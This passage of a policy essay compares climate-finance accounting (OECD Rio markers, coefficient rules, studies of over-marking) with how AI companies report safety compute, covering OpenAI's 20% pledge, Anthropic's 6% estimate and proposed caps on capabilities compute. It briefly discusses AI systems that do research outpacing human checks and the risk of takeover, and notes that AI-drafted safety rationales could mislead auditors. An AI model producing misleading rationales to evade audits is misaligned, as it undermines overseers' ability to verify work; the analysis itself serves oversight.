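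Enforcement is the other large difference. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and Burris received $1.75 million for bringing the Scripps case. An employee who noticed that an AI company had inflated a voluntary safety share would usually have no claim under the Act, because the company hadn't billed the government for anything.

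## Main and secondary purpose in climate aid

The US tax rules apply the same fraction, 25%, to every company's dual-function software. In climate aid, each government decides how much its own projects serve the climate and, in most cases, what fraction of their cost to count.

Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide and mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. They reached that level only in 2022, and the official total for 2024 was $136.7 billion, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. The next target is at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Much of the money comes from aid budgets, where dual-purpose work is common. For example, a better water supply in a region that is getting drier both improves people's health and helps them adapt to climate change.

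### Three scores

Donor governments report their projects to a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They give each project scores called Rio markers, after the 1992 Rio summit, which show whether it pursues certain environmental aims. One marker covers climate mitigation (reducing greenhouse gases), and another covers adaptation to the effects of warming.

The OECD (2026) defines three scores in its handbook for reporters. A climate aim is "principal" if the project "would not have been funded but for that objective". It is "significant" if the donor had other main reasons for the project but designed or adjusted it to help with the climate. A project is scored "not targeted" if the donor checked and found no real climate aim. A sea wall built because of rising seas would be principal. A road that the donor wanted anyway, but raised by a metre because of expected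 floods, would be significant. Efficient light bulbs in an ordinary building usually don't qualify.

The test for "principal" in earlier OECD guidance combined two questions: whether the donor would have undertaken the project without the climate aim, and whether it would have designed the project the same way. The 2026 handbook uses the second question to identify "significant" aims instead. This makes it harder for a project's climate aim to qualify as "principal". The raised road, for example, could arguably have passed the older test.

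The but-for test gives odd results when a project has two strong aims. Suppose a project costs $10 million, and the donor would pay $12 million for its health benefits alone or $11 million for its climate benefits alone. The donor would still fund it if either aim were removed, so neither is principal. If each aim were worth only $6 million, the donor would fund the project only if it served both, so both would be principal. The OECD allows a project to have several principal aims, so the less valuable project could count in full towards both the health and climate totals, and the more valuable one in full towards neither.

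Officials score a project by the purpose stated in its documents, not by its results. The OECD's example is a programme to help a health system treat diseases carried by water and insects. It can have the adaptation mark only if its documents say the donor designed it to cope with an increase in these diseases caused by climate change, even if the clinics would treat the same patients either way.

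This tempts donors to add a sentence about the climate, so the OECD recommends three steps for adaptation projects, especially those marked principal. The donor should set out the climate risks with evidence, state that it intends to address them, and show a direct link between those risks and the specific activities it funds.

### From marks to money

The OECD describes the markers as descriptive rather than strictly quantitative. A mark applies to the whole project, including parts that have little to do with the climate. But governments have to report amounts of money under the UN climate convention, which has no agreed method for calculating them. Most donors therefore convert their marks with a formula like this:

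climate finance = p × spending on principal projects + s × spending on significant projects

Thirty donors described their methods in the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024), and twenty of them mainly used fixed fractions. Of those twenty, Switzerland set p at 85% and the rest set it at 100%. Eight donors, including the European Union, set s at 40%. Six used 50%, Canada used 30%, and New Zealand used 30% or 50% depending on the project. Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia counted significant projects in full.

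Governments gave $47.6 billion of climate-marked aid directly to developing countries in 2024, according to preliminary figures from Donor Tracker. Climate was the principal aim for $18.3 billion of this and a secondary ("significant") aim for the remaining $29.3 billion. The table shows the results of applying five actual rules to the whole sum, as if it were one donor's portfolio.

| Rule | Principal | Significant | Climate finance, $ billion |
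|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 100% | 30% | 27.1 |
| European Union | 100% | 40% | 30.0 |
| Switzerland | 85% | 50% | 30.2 |
| Japan | 100% | 50% | 33.0 |
| Poland | 100% | 100% | 47.6 |

Poland's rule produces a climate aid total 76% higher than Canada's for the same projects with the same marks. Gurresø and Jackson (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency and Accountability in Climate Finance Mobilization*, think counting significant projects in full probably vastly overestimates climate aid. That may be true for the four countries that do it, but they are small donors, so the world total depends more on whether the large donors count significant projects at 30% or 50%.

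A low fraction s for secondary aims also makes it more tempting to call a secondary aim the main one. Under Canada's rule, moving a $10 million project from "not targeted" to "significant" adds $3 million, and moving it on to "principal" adds another $7 million. Under Poland's rule, the first move adds the full $10 million and the second adds nothing.

There is some evidence that 40% is too high. France's main development agency estimates each project's climate share, then derives the mark from it. Projects with a share from 5% to just under 50% are marked "significant", and those with a higher share are marked "principal". Its most common shares for significant projects were 22% for adaptation and 23% for mitigation. Finland, which also assesses projects individually, most often used 20% for adaptation and 10% for mitigation. The Netherlands usually applies 40%, but when it examined some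 of its larger significant programmes, it settled on shares between 1% and 27%.

These donors estimated the shares themselves and may have marked different kinds of project, but their typical shares are well below the fractions that most donors apply automatically. If s were 20%, the 2024 portfolio would come to $24.2 billion.

The same conversion would change the example ledger. If the French 50% threshold decides which aim is principal, safety is principal for the misuse safeguards, evaluations and interpretability, which total 20 units, and significant for the 20 units of RLHF. The company's safety share is then 26% under Canada's fractions, 28% under the EU's and 40% under Poland's, compared with 20% under a strict primary-purpose rule and 23.3% by logged time. Adding a secondary category raises the share above both of the last two figures because the three lines marked principal count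 entirely as safety. The French agency avoids this by reporting the share it estimates for each project and using the mark only as a label.

### Evidence of over-marking

Donors publish a description of each project alongside its marks, so outsiders can compare the two. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2011), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, did this for 21 donors. They searched the descriptions for words connected with mitigation or adaptation, then checked the matches by hand and removed those that used the words in an unrelated context. They also rechecked 8,854 projects that donors had marked but the search had not identified as relevant.

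An earlier version of the study by Michaelowa and Michaelowa covers 636,962 projects from 1995 to 2008, of which donors had given 10,414 a climate mark. About 41% of the marked projects were clearly relevant to the climate and 31% clearly were not, while the descriptions of the other 28% gave too little detail to tell. The irrelevant ones included a tobacco control project marked by New Zealand and a love film festival marked by Belgium. Belgium had also marked a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

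The result is no better in more recent data. Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023), in *Are international climate aid really climate-related?*, used automated text analysis and hand-coding to assess 63,195 marked projects from 2002 to 2018, and judged that 48.6% had nothing to do with the climate.

Malte Toetzke, Florian Egli and Anna Stünzi trained a language model on 1,500 climate projects, then used it to sort 2.7 million descriptions of aid projects from 2000 to 2019. It classified 80,023 projects, worth $80 billion, as climate finance. For 2016 to 2019, its total was about 64% below the official project assessments, according to Toetzke's account in Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022).

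A large part of the 64% gap that Toetzke's team found could come from its stricter definition rather than from wrong labels. The team counted a project only if climate was its primary focus, while donors also mark projects where climate is secondary, which they label "significant". In the 2024 portfolio, leaving out the significant projects would cut the marked total by 62%, from $47.6 billion to $18.3 billion, even if every mark were correct.

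The choice of baseline might also explain why the co-authors Toetzke and Egli give different figures for the gap. Egli (2022), in *COP27*, put it at around 40% for the same years. The principal projects alone total 39% less than the $30.0 billion that the EU's fractions give for 2024. Toetzke may have compared the model's total with all marked aid, and Egli with the smaller sums that donors officially claim, but neither explains the difference.

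Other estimates are lower. Gurresø and Jackson cite an over-reporting rate of 32% from a study by Borst, Wencker and Niekler, who used language models to check adaptation aid. These studies cover different years and define climate aid differently, so their percentages don't show whether marking has improved. In all of them, errors are too common for the marked totals to be trusted without checking.

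### Error, disagreement and inflation

Many wrong marks are probably honest mistakes. Michaelowa and Michaelowa suggest that officials coded projects in a hurry, confused the climate with the environment in general, or worked at head office and knew little about the project. The guidance was also confusing, because the climate marker officially covered only mitigation in the period they studied, but one OECD explanation of the scores referred to adaptation instead.

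Donors also missed projects that they could have claimed. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 12,238 unmarked projects with some link to the climate, more than the number of marked ones. This suggests that donors were not simply inflating their figures, although most of the unmarked projects concerned adaptation, which donors were not yet supposed to mark. Toetzke's team, using data up to 2019, also found substantial errors in both directions.

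If carelessness alone explained the errors, they should be unrelated to politics. Michaelowa and Michaelowa tested this by comparing marks with conditions in the donor country, while controlling for what the projects did. When green parties held one percentage point more of parliamentary seats, the share of all projects with a climate mark was about 0.1 percentage points higher. This difference matters because only 1.6% of projects had a mark at all. Over-marking was also slightly less common under left-wing governments, perhaps because they were more willing to pay for real climate projects.

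So governments seem to have marked more generously when voters cared about the environment. The evidence is limited, since the result for green parties was not statistically significant in two of the models, and all the factors together explained at most about 15% of the variation. Bayramoglu and colleagues found support for an electoral motive only among less wealthy donors. Neither study can show that a particular official knew a mark was wrong.

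Reported climate aid can also grow because donors check more of their aid for climate aims, even without new spending or false marks. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* reports that donors had not checked $37.4 billion of their aid in 2009, and that this had fallen to $4.0 billion by 2021. Some of the apparent growth must come from donors starting to mark the kinds of projects they had long funded.

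Applying the same labelling standard to every year can help distinguish new work from existing work that has been relabelled. Development Initiatives trained a language model on the projects that Britain's foreign ministry classed as climate finance in 2022 and applied it to the ministry's projects from earlier years. Growth that remains under a constant standard is more likely to be real. An auditor with an AI company's project list could use the same method to check growth in the work it labels as safety.

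Britain, which had been one of the stricter donors, then openly widened its definition of climate finance in 2023 to bring it closer to those of others. The change did not require anyone to mark spending falsely. Gabbatiss, Deleja-Hotko and colleagues (2024), in *COP29*, report an independent audit's finding that it added £1.7 billion to projected spending without any new money.

Audits in Denmark, the Netherlands and the EU found significant evidence that donors had mislabelled projects or overstated their relevance. The OECD screens the data and asks donors to revise projects whose titles and descriptions show no clear link to an environmental aim, but it can't change a mark itself.

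Donors can reasonably reply that they score projects from the full documents, while outside researchers usually see only a short description. Adaptation also depends on local conditions, so a water project may be ordinary development work in one country and a response to drought in another. The OECD also wants donors to build climate aims into ordinary roads, schools and farms, and a road that does this well may still look ordinary. These points could explain many of the doubtful cases, although they don't explain the film festival.

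Some of the disagreement is about policy and would remain even if every project were perfectly documented. Gabbatiss and colleagues found at least $6.5 billion of climate-marked aid from 2012 to 2021 in projects involving coal, oil or gas. Defenders say that a more efficient power plant emits less than the plant a country would otherwise use. Critics accept that some of these projects may be useful but don't think they should count as climate aid. The OECD's current guidance matches the critics' view on the most carbon-intensive projects, which should not be marked as mitigation even when they are linked to emission cuts.

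### Counting only the climate component

The multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, identify the climate components of a project and count only those, so they don't need a fraction for secondary aims. If a bank lends $100 million for a port and $15 million of that pays for protection against rising seas, it reports $15 million. A government that funded the same port and marked adaptation as significant would report $30 million under Canada's rule and $50 million under Japan's.

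This is more precise, and an auditor can ask which contract or piece of equipment the $15 million paid for. It still leaves a lot of room for judgement. The Center for Global Development's *Has the $100 Billion Climate Goal Been Reached?* notes that the African Development Bank reported 15% of its operations as climate finance in 2015 and 45% of an unchanged total by 2022. The bank may have changed what it funded, but we can't tell from these figures alone. Gurresø and Jackson cite Oxfam's estimate that the World Bank's climate finance could be overstated by as much as 40%.

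The bigger limitation is that the project must have a climate component. In 2023 Proparco, a French development lender, lent €20 million to a company that runs airports in Cabo Verde. Proparco reported that 20% of the financing would have climate benefits, through measures such as renewable energy and LED lighting. An auditor could check the spending on lighting and solar panels. But the airport company also wants more passengers, and counting the lighting separately leaves out the emissions from any extra flights.

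An AI company could use component counting for a filter that blocks dangerous requests or for a set of tests that only the safety team uses. The training run in the "I don't know" project has no separate safety component, so it would get no safety credit. This strictness at least makes the rule hard to abuse.

### When the reporter assigns the purpose

In climate aid, the donor writes the project documents, chooses the mark and usually chooses the fraction of funding to count. Because the marks are public, outsiders can apply their own fractions instead. The ONE Campaign's *The Climate Finance Files Methodology* counts 100% of principal projects and 40% of significant ones for every donor. If an AI company published its marks and project costs separately, readers could apply their own fractions to its research too.

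The mark itself is harder to correct, because it depends on what the donor would have done without the climate aim. The same question is awkward for AI companies. If Christiano is right that they would have developed RLHF anyway for commercial reasons, safety does not count as a principal aim of much of that work, even if it influenced the design. It probably doesn't count as one for the "I don't know" project either, because customers would pay for a model that makes fewer errors. A company could reply that it would have dropped the project without its safety team's support, and an outsider would have little evidence either way.

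Requiring better documentation would help with the worst cases. Under the OECD's three steps, a company would have to give evidence of a danger, state its intention to reduce it, and link the danger to the work it paid for. A team training a model to write faster code would struggle with the third step. A team training a model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing facts would pass all three easily, since invented facts are a real danger and the training directly reduces them. But passing would show only that a project has a genuine safety aim, and the company could still call that aim the main one when it was secondary.

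A company could easily use a language model to draft a plausible safety rationale for every project, and a classifier that reads only descriptions would have trouble telling these from rationales that had shaped the work. An auditor would do better to look for documents written before the company approved the money, and to check whether the safety aim changed anything in the budget or the design.

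## Two company figures: OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6%

AI companies have mostly published single percentages, whereas climate donors publish a list of projects with their marks, so outsiders can recount them. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to one kind of safety research, and a year later it restated the promise in different words. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6% of its research compute during one week in July.

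### The 2023 pledge and the 2024 version

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced the pledge in a post, *Introducing Superalignment*. They were to lead a new team that aimed to solve the main technical problems within those four years.

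Leike and Sutskever described the effort as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. By that description, a filter for dangerous requests wouldn't count towards the 20%. They also expected many other teams to contribute, so superintelligence alignment work elsewhere in the company arguably would count.

OpenAI didn't state how much compute it had secured in total, or whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received. But the pledge covered only compute secured "to date" in July 2023, so later purchases wouldn't increase the amount promised.

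Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing several people who knew about the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more processors. According to the article, it was never clear whether OpenAI owed 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it at the end.

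Kahn's sources were anonymous, though Leike's complaint supports their account. The account doesn't quite establish that OpenAI broke the pledge, because less than one of the four years had passed. OpenAI could still have delivered most of the compute later, but the team meant to lead the work no longer existed.

OpenAI said at the time that it was integrating the group's work into its wider research. At the end of July 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023. In a letter to US senators that week, OpenAI also described the pledge as running over several years and as having always covered safety efforts throughout the company.

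OpenAI's claim about the team is reasonable, since Leike and Sutskever had expected others to contribute. The rest of its account is harder to reconcile with their post, where they separated superintelligence alignment from other safety work. Neither statement includes a reason for this difference in scope.

### Twenty per cent of what?

Compute budgets grow so fast that it matters a lot when the total is measured. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. Suppose a company's compute grows at that rate. On the day of its pledge, it has secured 100 units of compute a year, and it uses all of it in the first year.

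| Year | Compute used | 20% of the original capacity | 20% of that year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 20 | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 540 |
| Total | 4,000 | 80 | 800 |

If the company owes 20% of its original capacity every year, it owes 80 units in total, or 2% of the compute it uses over the four years. If it owes 5% of that capacity a year, it owes 20 units, or 0.5%. A pledge of 20% of current compute comes to 800 units. Altman gave no date for his total, so he may have meant current compute, or he may still have meant the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

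The kind of work that counts also changed. Suppose the invented company spends 1% of each year's compute on aligning superintelligence and 19% on everything else it calls safety, such as misuse filters, tests before release, and training models to refuse dangerous requests. In the fourth year, these come to 27 and 513 units.

| Safety work counted in year 4 | Share of the original 100 units | Share of that year's 2,700 units |
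|---|---|---|
| Aligning superintelligence only (27 units) | 27% | 1% |
| All safety efforts (540 units) | 540% | 20% |

In its fourth year, the company can truthfully claim to have reached 20% under the 2023 wording, and also under the 2024 wording applied to current compute, while spending 1% of its compute on the problem the original pledge addressed. If it measures the broad list of safety work against the original total, the pledge hardly constrains it.

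In the first year, by contrast, the company uses one unit for aligning superintelligence, when a fifth of its capacity would be 20. It already meets the broader pledge. With this growth path, the 2023 wording is much harder to meet at first and gets easier every year. Over all four years, the company uses 40 units for aligning superintelligence, which is half the required amount if the pledge means 80 units and twice that amount if it means 20.

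OpenAI's four-year period runs until July 2027. If its compute has grown about as fast as its spending, a fifth of its mid-2023 capacity was less than 1% of its mid-2026 capacity. OpenAI could still give that much to superintelligence alignment without much effect on its other work. It doesn't seem to have published a measured share under either wording.

### How Anthropic arrived at 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, estimates that safety research took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. It proposes that AI companies measure how they allocate compute, how much AI research AI itself does, and how well people oversee AI agents.

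Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company didn't count work that improves both capability and safety as safety research, and it left out a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers. It also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share doesn't directly measure how much effort goes into safety.

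Excluding mixed work from the safety figure makes the 6% harder to inflate. But the other 94% apparently includes all the mixed work, so it is not a capabilities share. Dean and Larsen also exclude mixed work from the safety figure in the disclosure format they proposed two months later.

That matters to Anthropic's critics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's approach to AI legislation, also objected to its massive internal use of compute to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated this as ordinary business that predated his call for the industry to slow down. A critic who put that use at 94% would be counting every dual-use project as pure acceleration, and one who gave a much lower number would have to guess how much of the work is dual-use. IT之家 doesn't report the dual-use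 share or define safety research.

A program seems to have sorted the jobs. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, outsiders would need two things to check the compute figure. These are category definitions published alongside the figure and a second run of the classifier on a random sample. The same post also covers the share of research tasks that Claude leads, which Anthropic measured by having Claude study how staff did each task and a separate Claude model grade the result. The compute classifier may have worked in a similar way, though that is a guess.

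The post has a second compute figure, 12%, which news reports describe in two ways. IT之家 and PyTorchKR describe it as the safety share of the compute used in AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-led research's share of all research compute.

Both readings are possible. If the first is right, AI-led research used at most half of the research compute, since otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. The second would fit with limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, an idea that EconoTimes says Anthropic discusses in the post. Two accounts against one is weak evidence, so it seems safer not to rely on the 12% figure.

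### Small changes to a small number

Call the week's research compute 100 units, of which Anthropic counted 6 as safety. Let m be the mixed compute, f the fraction of it that someone decides to count as safety, and c the compute used by the safety classifiers, which sits outside the 100. Then

safety share = (6 + f × m + c) / (100 + c)

Anthropic's figure sets both f and c to zero. To see how much this matters, suppose that the 6 included neither post-training (all training after pretraining, including RLHF) nor evaluations, and that these used 25 and 5 of the 100 units respectively, both invented numbers.

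| Change to the count | Safety units | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Add a tenth of post-training | 8.5 | 100 | 8.5% |
| Add all evaluations | 11 | 100 | 11% |
| Add classifiers (6 units) | 12 | 106 | 11.3% |
| Add 40% of post-training and 60% of evaluations | 19 | 100 | 19% |
| Add all post-training and evaluations | 36 | 100 | 36% |
| Remove a third of the work already counted | 4 | 100 | 4% |

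Each reclassified unit adds one percentage point to the share, a sixth of the published 6%. Applying the logged safety time from the example ledger, 40% for RLHF and 60% for evaluations, more than triples the share. The company could reach 20% without doing any new safety research by reclassifying 14 units, a little over half of its post-training.

The row for classifiers follows the proportions in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, where classifiers use 4% of all compute and research uses 68%. At that share, 6% of research compute would be about 4% of all compute.

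The last row shows that "conservative" refers to the work Anthropic left out. The 6 units it counted could still include research that later helps capabilities, as the work on induction heads did, and a stricter auditor might remove some of that research.

Errors by the classifier would also have a large effect, because there is so much more non-safety compute for it to mislabel. Suppose it recognises 95% of safety compute correctly but also labels 2% of everything else as safety. With t as the true safety share in per cent, the reported figure is

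0.95 × t + 0.02 × (100 − t) = 6

which gives a t of 4.3%. An error rate of 2% sounds small, but here it produces almost a third of the reported safety work. If the classifier instead never mislabelled other work but missed 30% of the safety work, the true share would be 8.6%.

Anthropic's figure also covers only one week, which can't show what is normal. Large training runs start and stop, while safety experiments may use a fairly steady amount of compute. If safety uses 6 units in a week when a large run raises the total to 150, its share is 4%. If it uses the same 6 units just after a run has ended, when the total is 60, its share is 10%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked a flattering week.

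Anthropic's warning about compute and effort is reasonable, and the difference could be large. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, and each of them uses a quarter as much compute as each of the others, safety has 20% of the staff and 5.9% of the compute. The company could accurately publish either figure as its safety share.

The percentage also doesn't show how much money goes to safety research. Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and close to $10 billion for July to September 2026. If research took two-thirds of that quarter's spending and the July week was typical, safety research cost about $400 million in three months, nearly as much as the whole 2023 bill. The $400 million figure is rough, because the spending covers more than processor time. If a company's compute spending quadruples every year, its safety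 share can fall by half in a year even though its safety compute doubles.

### Letting outsiders check

Anthropic wrote in a post that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

 That holds for the quantity but not for the label on each job, and the 6% depends on both.

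The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the compute share. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

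An evaluator who reran Anthropic's classifier on a random sample of jobs could confirm that the company had used it as described, but would repeat any mistakes the classifier made. To find those, someone would have to read a sample of jobs and label them without seeing the classifier's labels. The evaluator would also need to know that the sample came from all of the company's compute, which is why Lifland wants auditors to look for hidden uses as well as check the declared ones.

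Confidentiality could limit what evaluators can tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a related question, how much AI is speeding up research at the company. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

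An evaluator of the compute figure might likewise be able to confirm the 6% but not to describe the jobs behind it. Readers would then know that Anthropic had applied its own definition correctly, but they couldn't apply a different one. Publishing the mixed share as a separate percentage would solve much of this problem and reveal far less to competitors than a list of projects would.

Anthropic has two places where it could report such figures more formally. One is its yearly account of progress towards its charter, the *Public Benefit Report*. In the foreword to the 2026 report, Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". The report assesses progress under five broad goals, the first of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. A safety share measures what a company puts in, so it can't show whether the company is closer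 to that goal. But an annual figure with a fixed definition wouldn't depend on one week in July.

The other is the financial reporting that comes with a stock-market listing, for which Anthropic filed in October 2026. Investors can sue over materially false statements in such a filing, which is why Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to move into companies' financial reports. Liability would make a company more careful not to invent numbers, but an openly stated, generous definition of safety would probably not count as false.

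### One company, three percentages

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% differ in almost every respect that affects the result, so they don't show that Anthropic does less than a third as much for safety as OpenAI promised.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of figure | Pledge | Pledge | Estimate of actual use |
| What counts as safety | Aligning superintelligence | Safety efforts across the company | Safety research, without mixed work or classifiers |
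| Total | Compute secured by July 2023 | Computing resources, with no date | Compute used for AI research and development |
| Period | Four years | Not stated | One week |

Even a total for all of a company's compute depends on which compute counts as the company's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers and share the revenue. Whether that compute counts as the developer's is debatable, and including it would lower the developer's safety share without any change in its research.

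The invented company from the OpenAI example shows how far apart the three definitions are. In its fourth year it uses 2,700 units, 1,800 of them for research and development and the rest for serving customers and running safety classifiers. Its safety efforts use 540 units: 27 for aligning superintelligence, 81 for other research that serves only safety, 324 for mixed research and 108 for the classifiers.

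| Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | (27 + 81) / 1,800 | 6% |
| OpenAI, 2024, applied to current compute | 540 / 2,700 | 20% |
| OpenAI, 2023, applied to the original capacity | 27 / 100 | 27% |

All three percentages describe the same company in the same year. According to IT之家, Anthropic acknowledges that comparisons between developers would need a common method and independent checks. To convert Anthropic's 6% into a figure under OpenAI's 2024 wording, a reader would need to know how much compute went to mixed research, how much the classifiers used, and what fraction of all compute went to research. IT之家 and EconoTimes report none of these.

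## A proposal to count most dual-use work as capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic published figures about safety work. Two proposals from 17 November 2026 focus instead on capabilities work, and would limit the compute that companies use for it. Both count dual-use research as capabilities by default, so nearly all of it counts towards the limit.

### Slowing AI by limiting compute

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing as controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. Much of the worry is that AI systems that do AI research could build stronger successors faster than people can check them.

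*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three approaches to pacing: limits on inputs such as compute, safety tests that a company must pass before continuing, and direct limits on the speed of progress. A cap on capabilities compute is an input limit. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they're easy to measure and agree to.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by automated research. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

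Lifland argues that capping only large training runs, though simpler to enforce, would leave a "software overhang". If a company stopped its large runs for a year but kept experimenting, it might find a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute. Its next large run could then produce a sudden jump in capability, and somebody might steal the method in the meantime. So the cap has to cover experiments too, but safety experiments often look like capabilities experiments.

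The AI Futures Project had tried to avoid this problem in August. One of its options would make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. It expected that "most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities", which a regulator would struggle to separate. Companies would therefore have to publish the results and most of the code from work done with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

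Publication could also make safety experiments less relevant to a company's real models, because the company might keep its best production code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it. The AI Futures Project suggested starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities.

The November proposals go back to classifying research. They count almost all dual-use work as capabilities, which avoids having to divide it.

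### Westover and Sheffield's definition

Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capabilities activities. Cutting the compute used for these activities should slow AI progress substantially. This should remain true when companies change or relabel their work to escape the definition. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it.

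The experts don't have to agree on how useful the work is. One might think an RLHF run will speed up AI a lot, and another might think it will hardly matter, but both can see that it trains a model on people's preferences. The proposal therefore doesn't require settling the dispute between Christiano and his critics.

Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would be simple and would satisfy all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield still propose exemptions, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". These would let companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and give outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both exemptions.

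Their preference for wrongly including work over wrongly exempting it amounts to a low threshold of suspicion. Let p be the probability that a job advances capabilities, and suppose that wrongly exempting it does k times as much harm as wrongly including it. The expected harm from exempting the job is p × k, and from including it 1 − p, so an auditor should count it as capabilities if

p > 1 / (1 + k)

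If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%, the same as in the rounding of paper titles. If wrongly exempting work is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

This uncertainty isn't the main issue for most dual-use work. An RLHF run that improves a chatbot's answers certainly has a capabilities effect, so the auditor counts it as capabilities work, however much it also contributes to safety.

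Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses very little compute as negligible. This makes sense for a cap measured in compute, since misclassifying a job that uses 0.1% of the total moves the result by only 0.1 percentage points. But an experiment that uses little compute can still matter a lot, as the induction-heads work on small models did. The best defence of the rule is that turning such an idea into a leading model usually takes a large training run, which the cap would cover.

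### What "narrow" has to mean

The requirement about redescribed work suggests a strict test of narrowness for both exemptions. The job should do little for general capabilities even if the company would like it to do more, and a good reason for running it isn't enough.

Under this proposal, a filter that blocks requests about nerve agents should count as safety work, because it does only one thing and a company can't easily use it to build a better model. Teaching a model to reason more carefully about whether a request is dangerous is less likely to count, because more careful reasoning could also help the model solve physics problems.

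Adapting a chatbot to one hospital's record format should qualify for the product development exemption. A better coding assistant probably shouldn't, even if the company builds it only for paying customers, because the company's own researchers can use it too and the cap is meant to slow automated research. The two exemptions can overlap, since the hospital might want the chatbot to stop inventing doses.

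### Dean and Larsen's categories

Dean and Larsen propose a reporting system to go with the cap. A company would log every job on its processors, including who started it, how many processor-hours it used and, for research jobs, the code and data. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else.

The proposal defines capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", explicitly including work that also benefits safety. The main examples are experimenting with ways to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these.

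Their wording is less strict elsewhere. Non-capabilities research may have "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and models run internally for safety must not have "significant" ones. They also write that the exact definition isn't very important as long as companies can't use exempt compute in ways that have "large" effects. A project that makes a model slightly better at coding would count as capabilities work under "any" but probably not under "significant". Safety research often has some small practical benefit, so the choice of word could decide how a company classifies much of it.

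Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use later trained on | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

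They describe the 2% as a subset of customer use, but the figures add up to 100% only if it is separate from the 19%. The 2% counts towards capabilities, which total 66% before the change and 20% after it (the 1% in the second column follows from that total).

When a company trains on customer use, the compute for that use is another joint cost. Suppose a customer asks a model to repair a program, rejects two attempts and accepts the third. The company has served the customer and also obtained an example of a good repair. If it trains a later model on that exchange, Dean and Larsen count all the exchange's compute as capabilities, even though the customer paid for the answer. Otherwise a company could generate training data through its products and report the compute as customer service.

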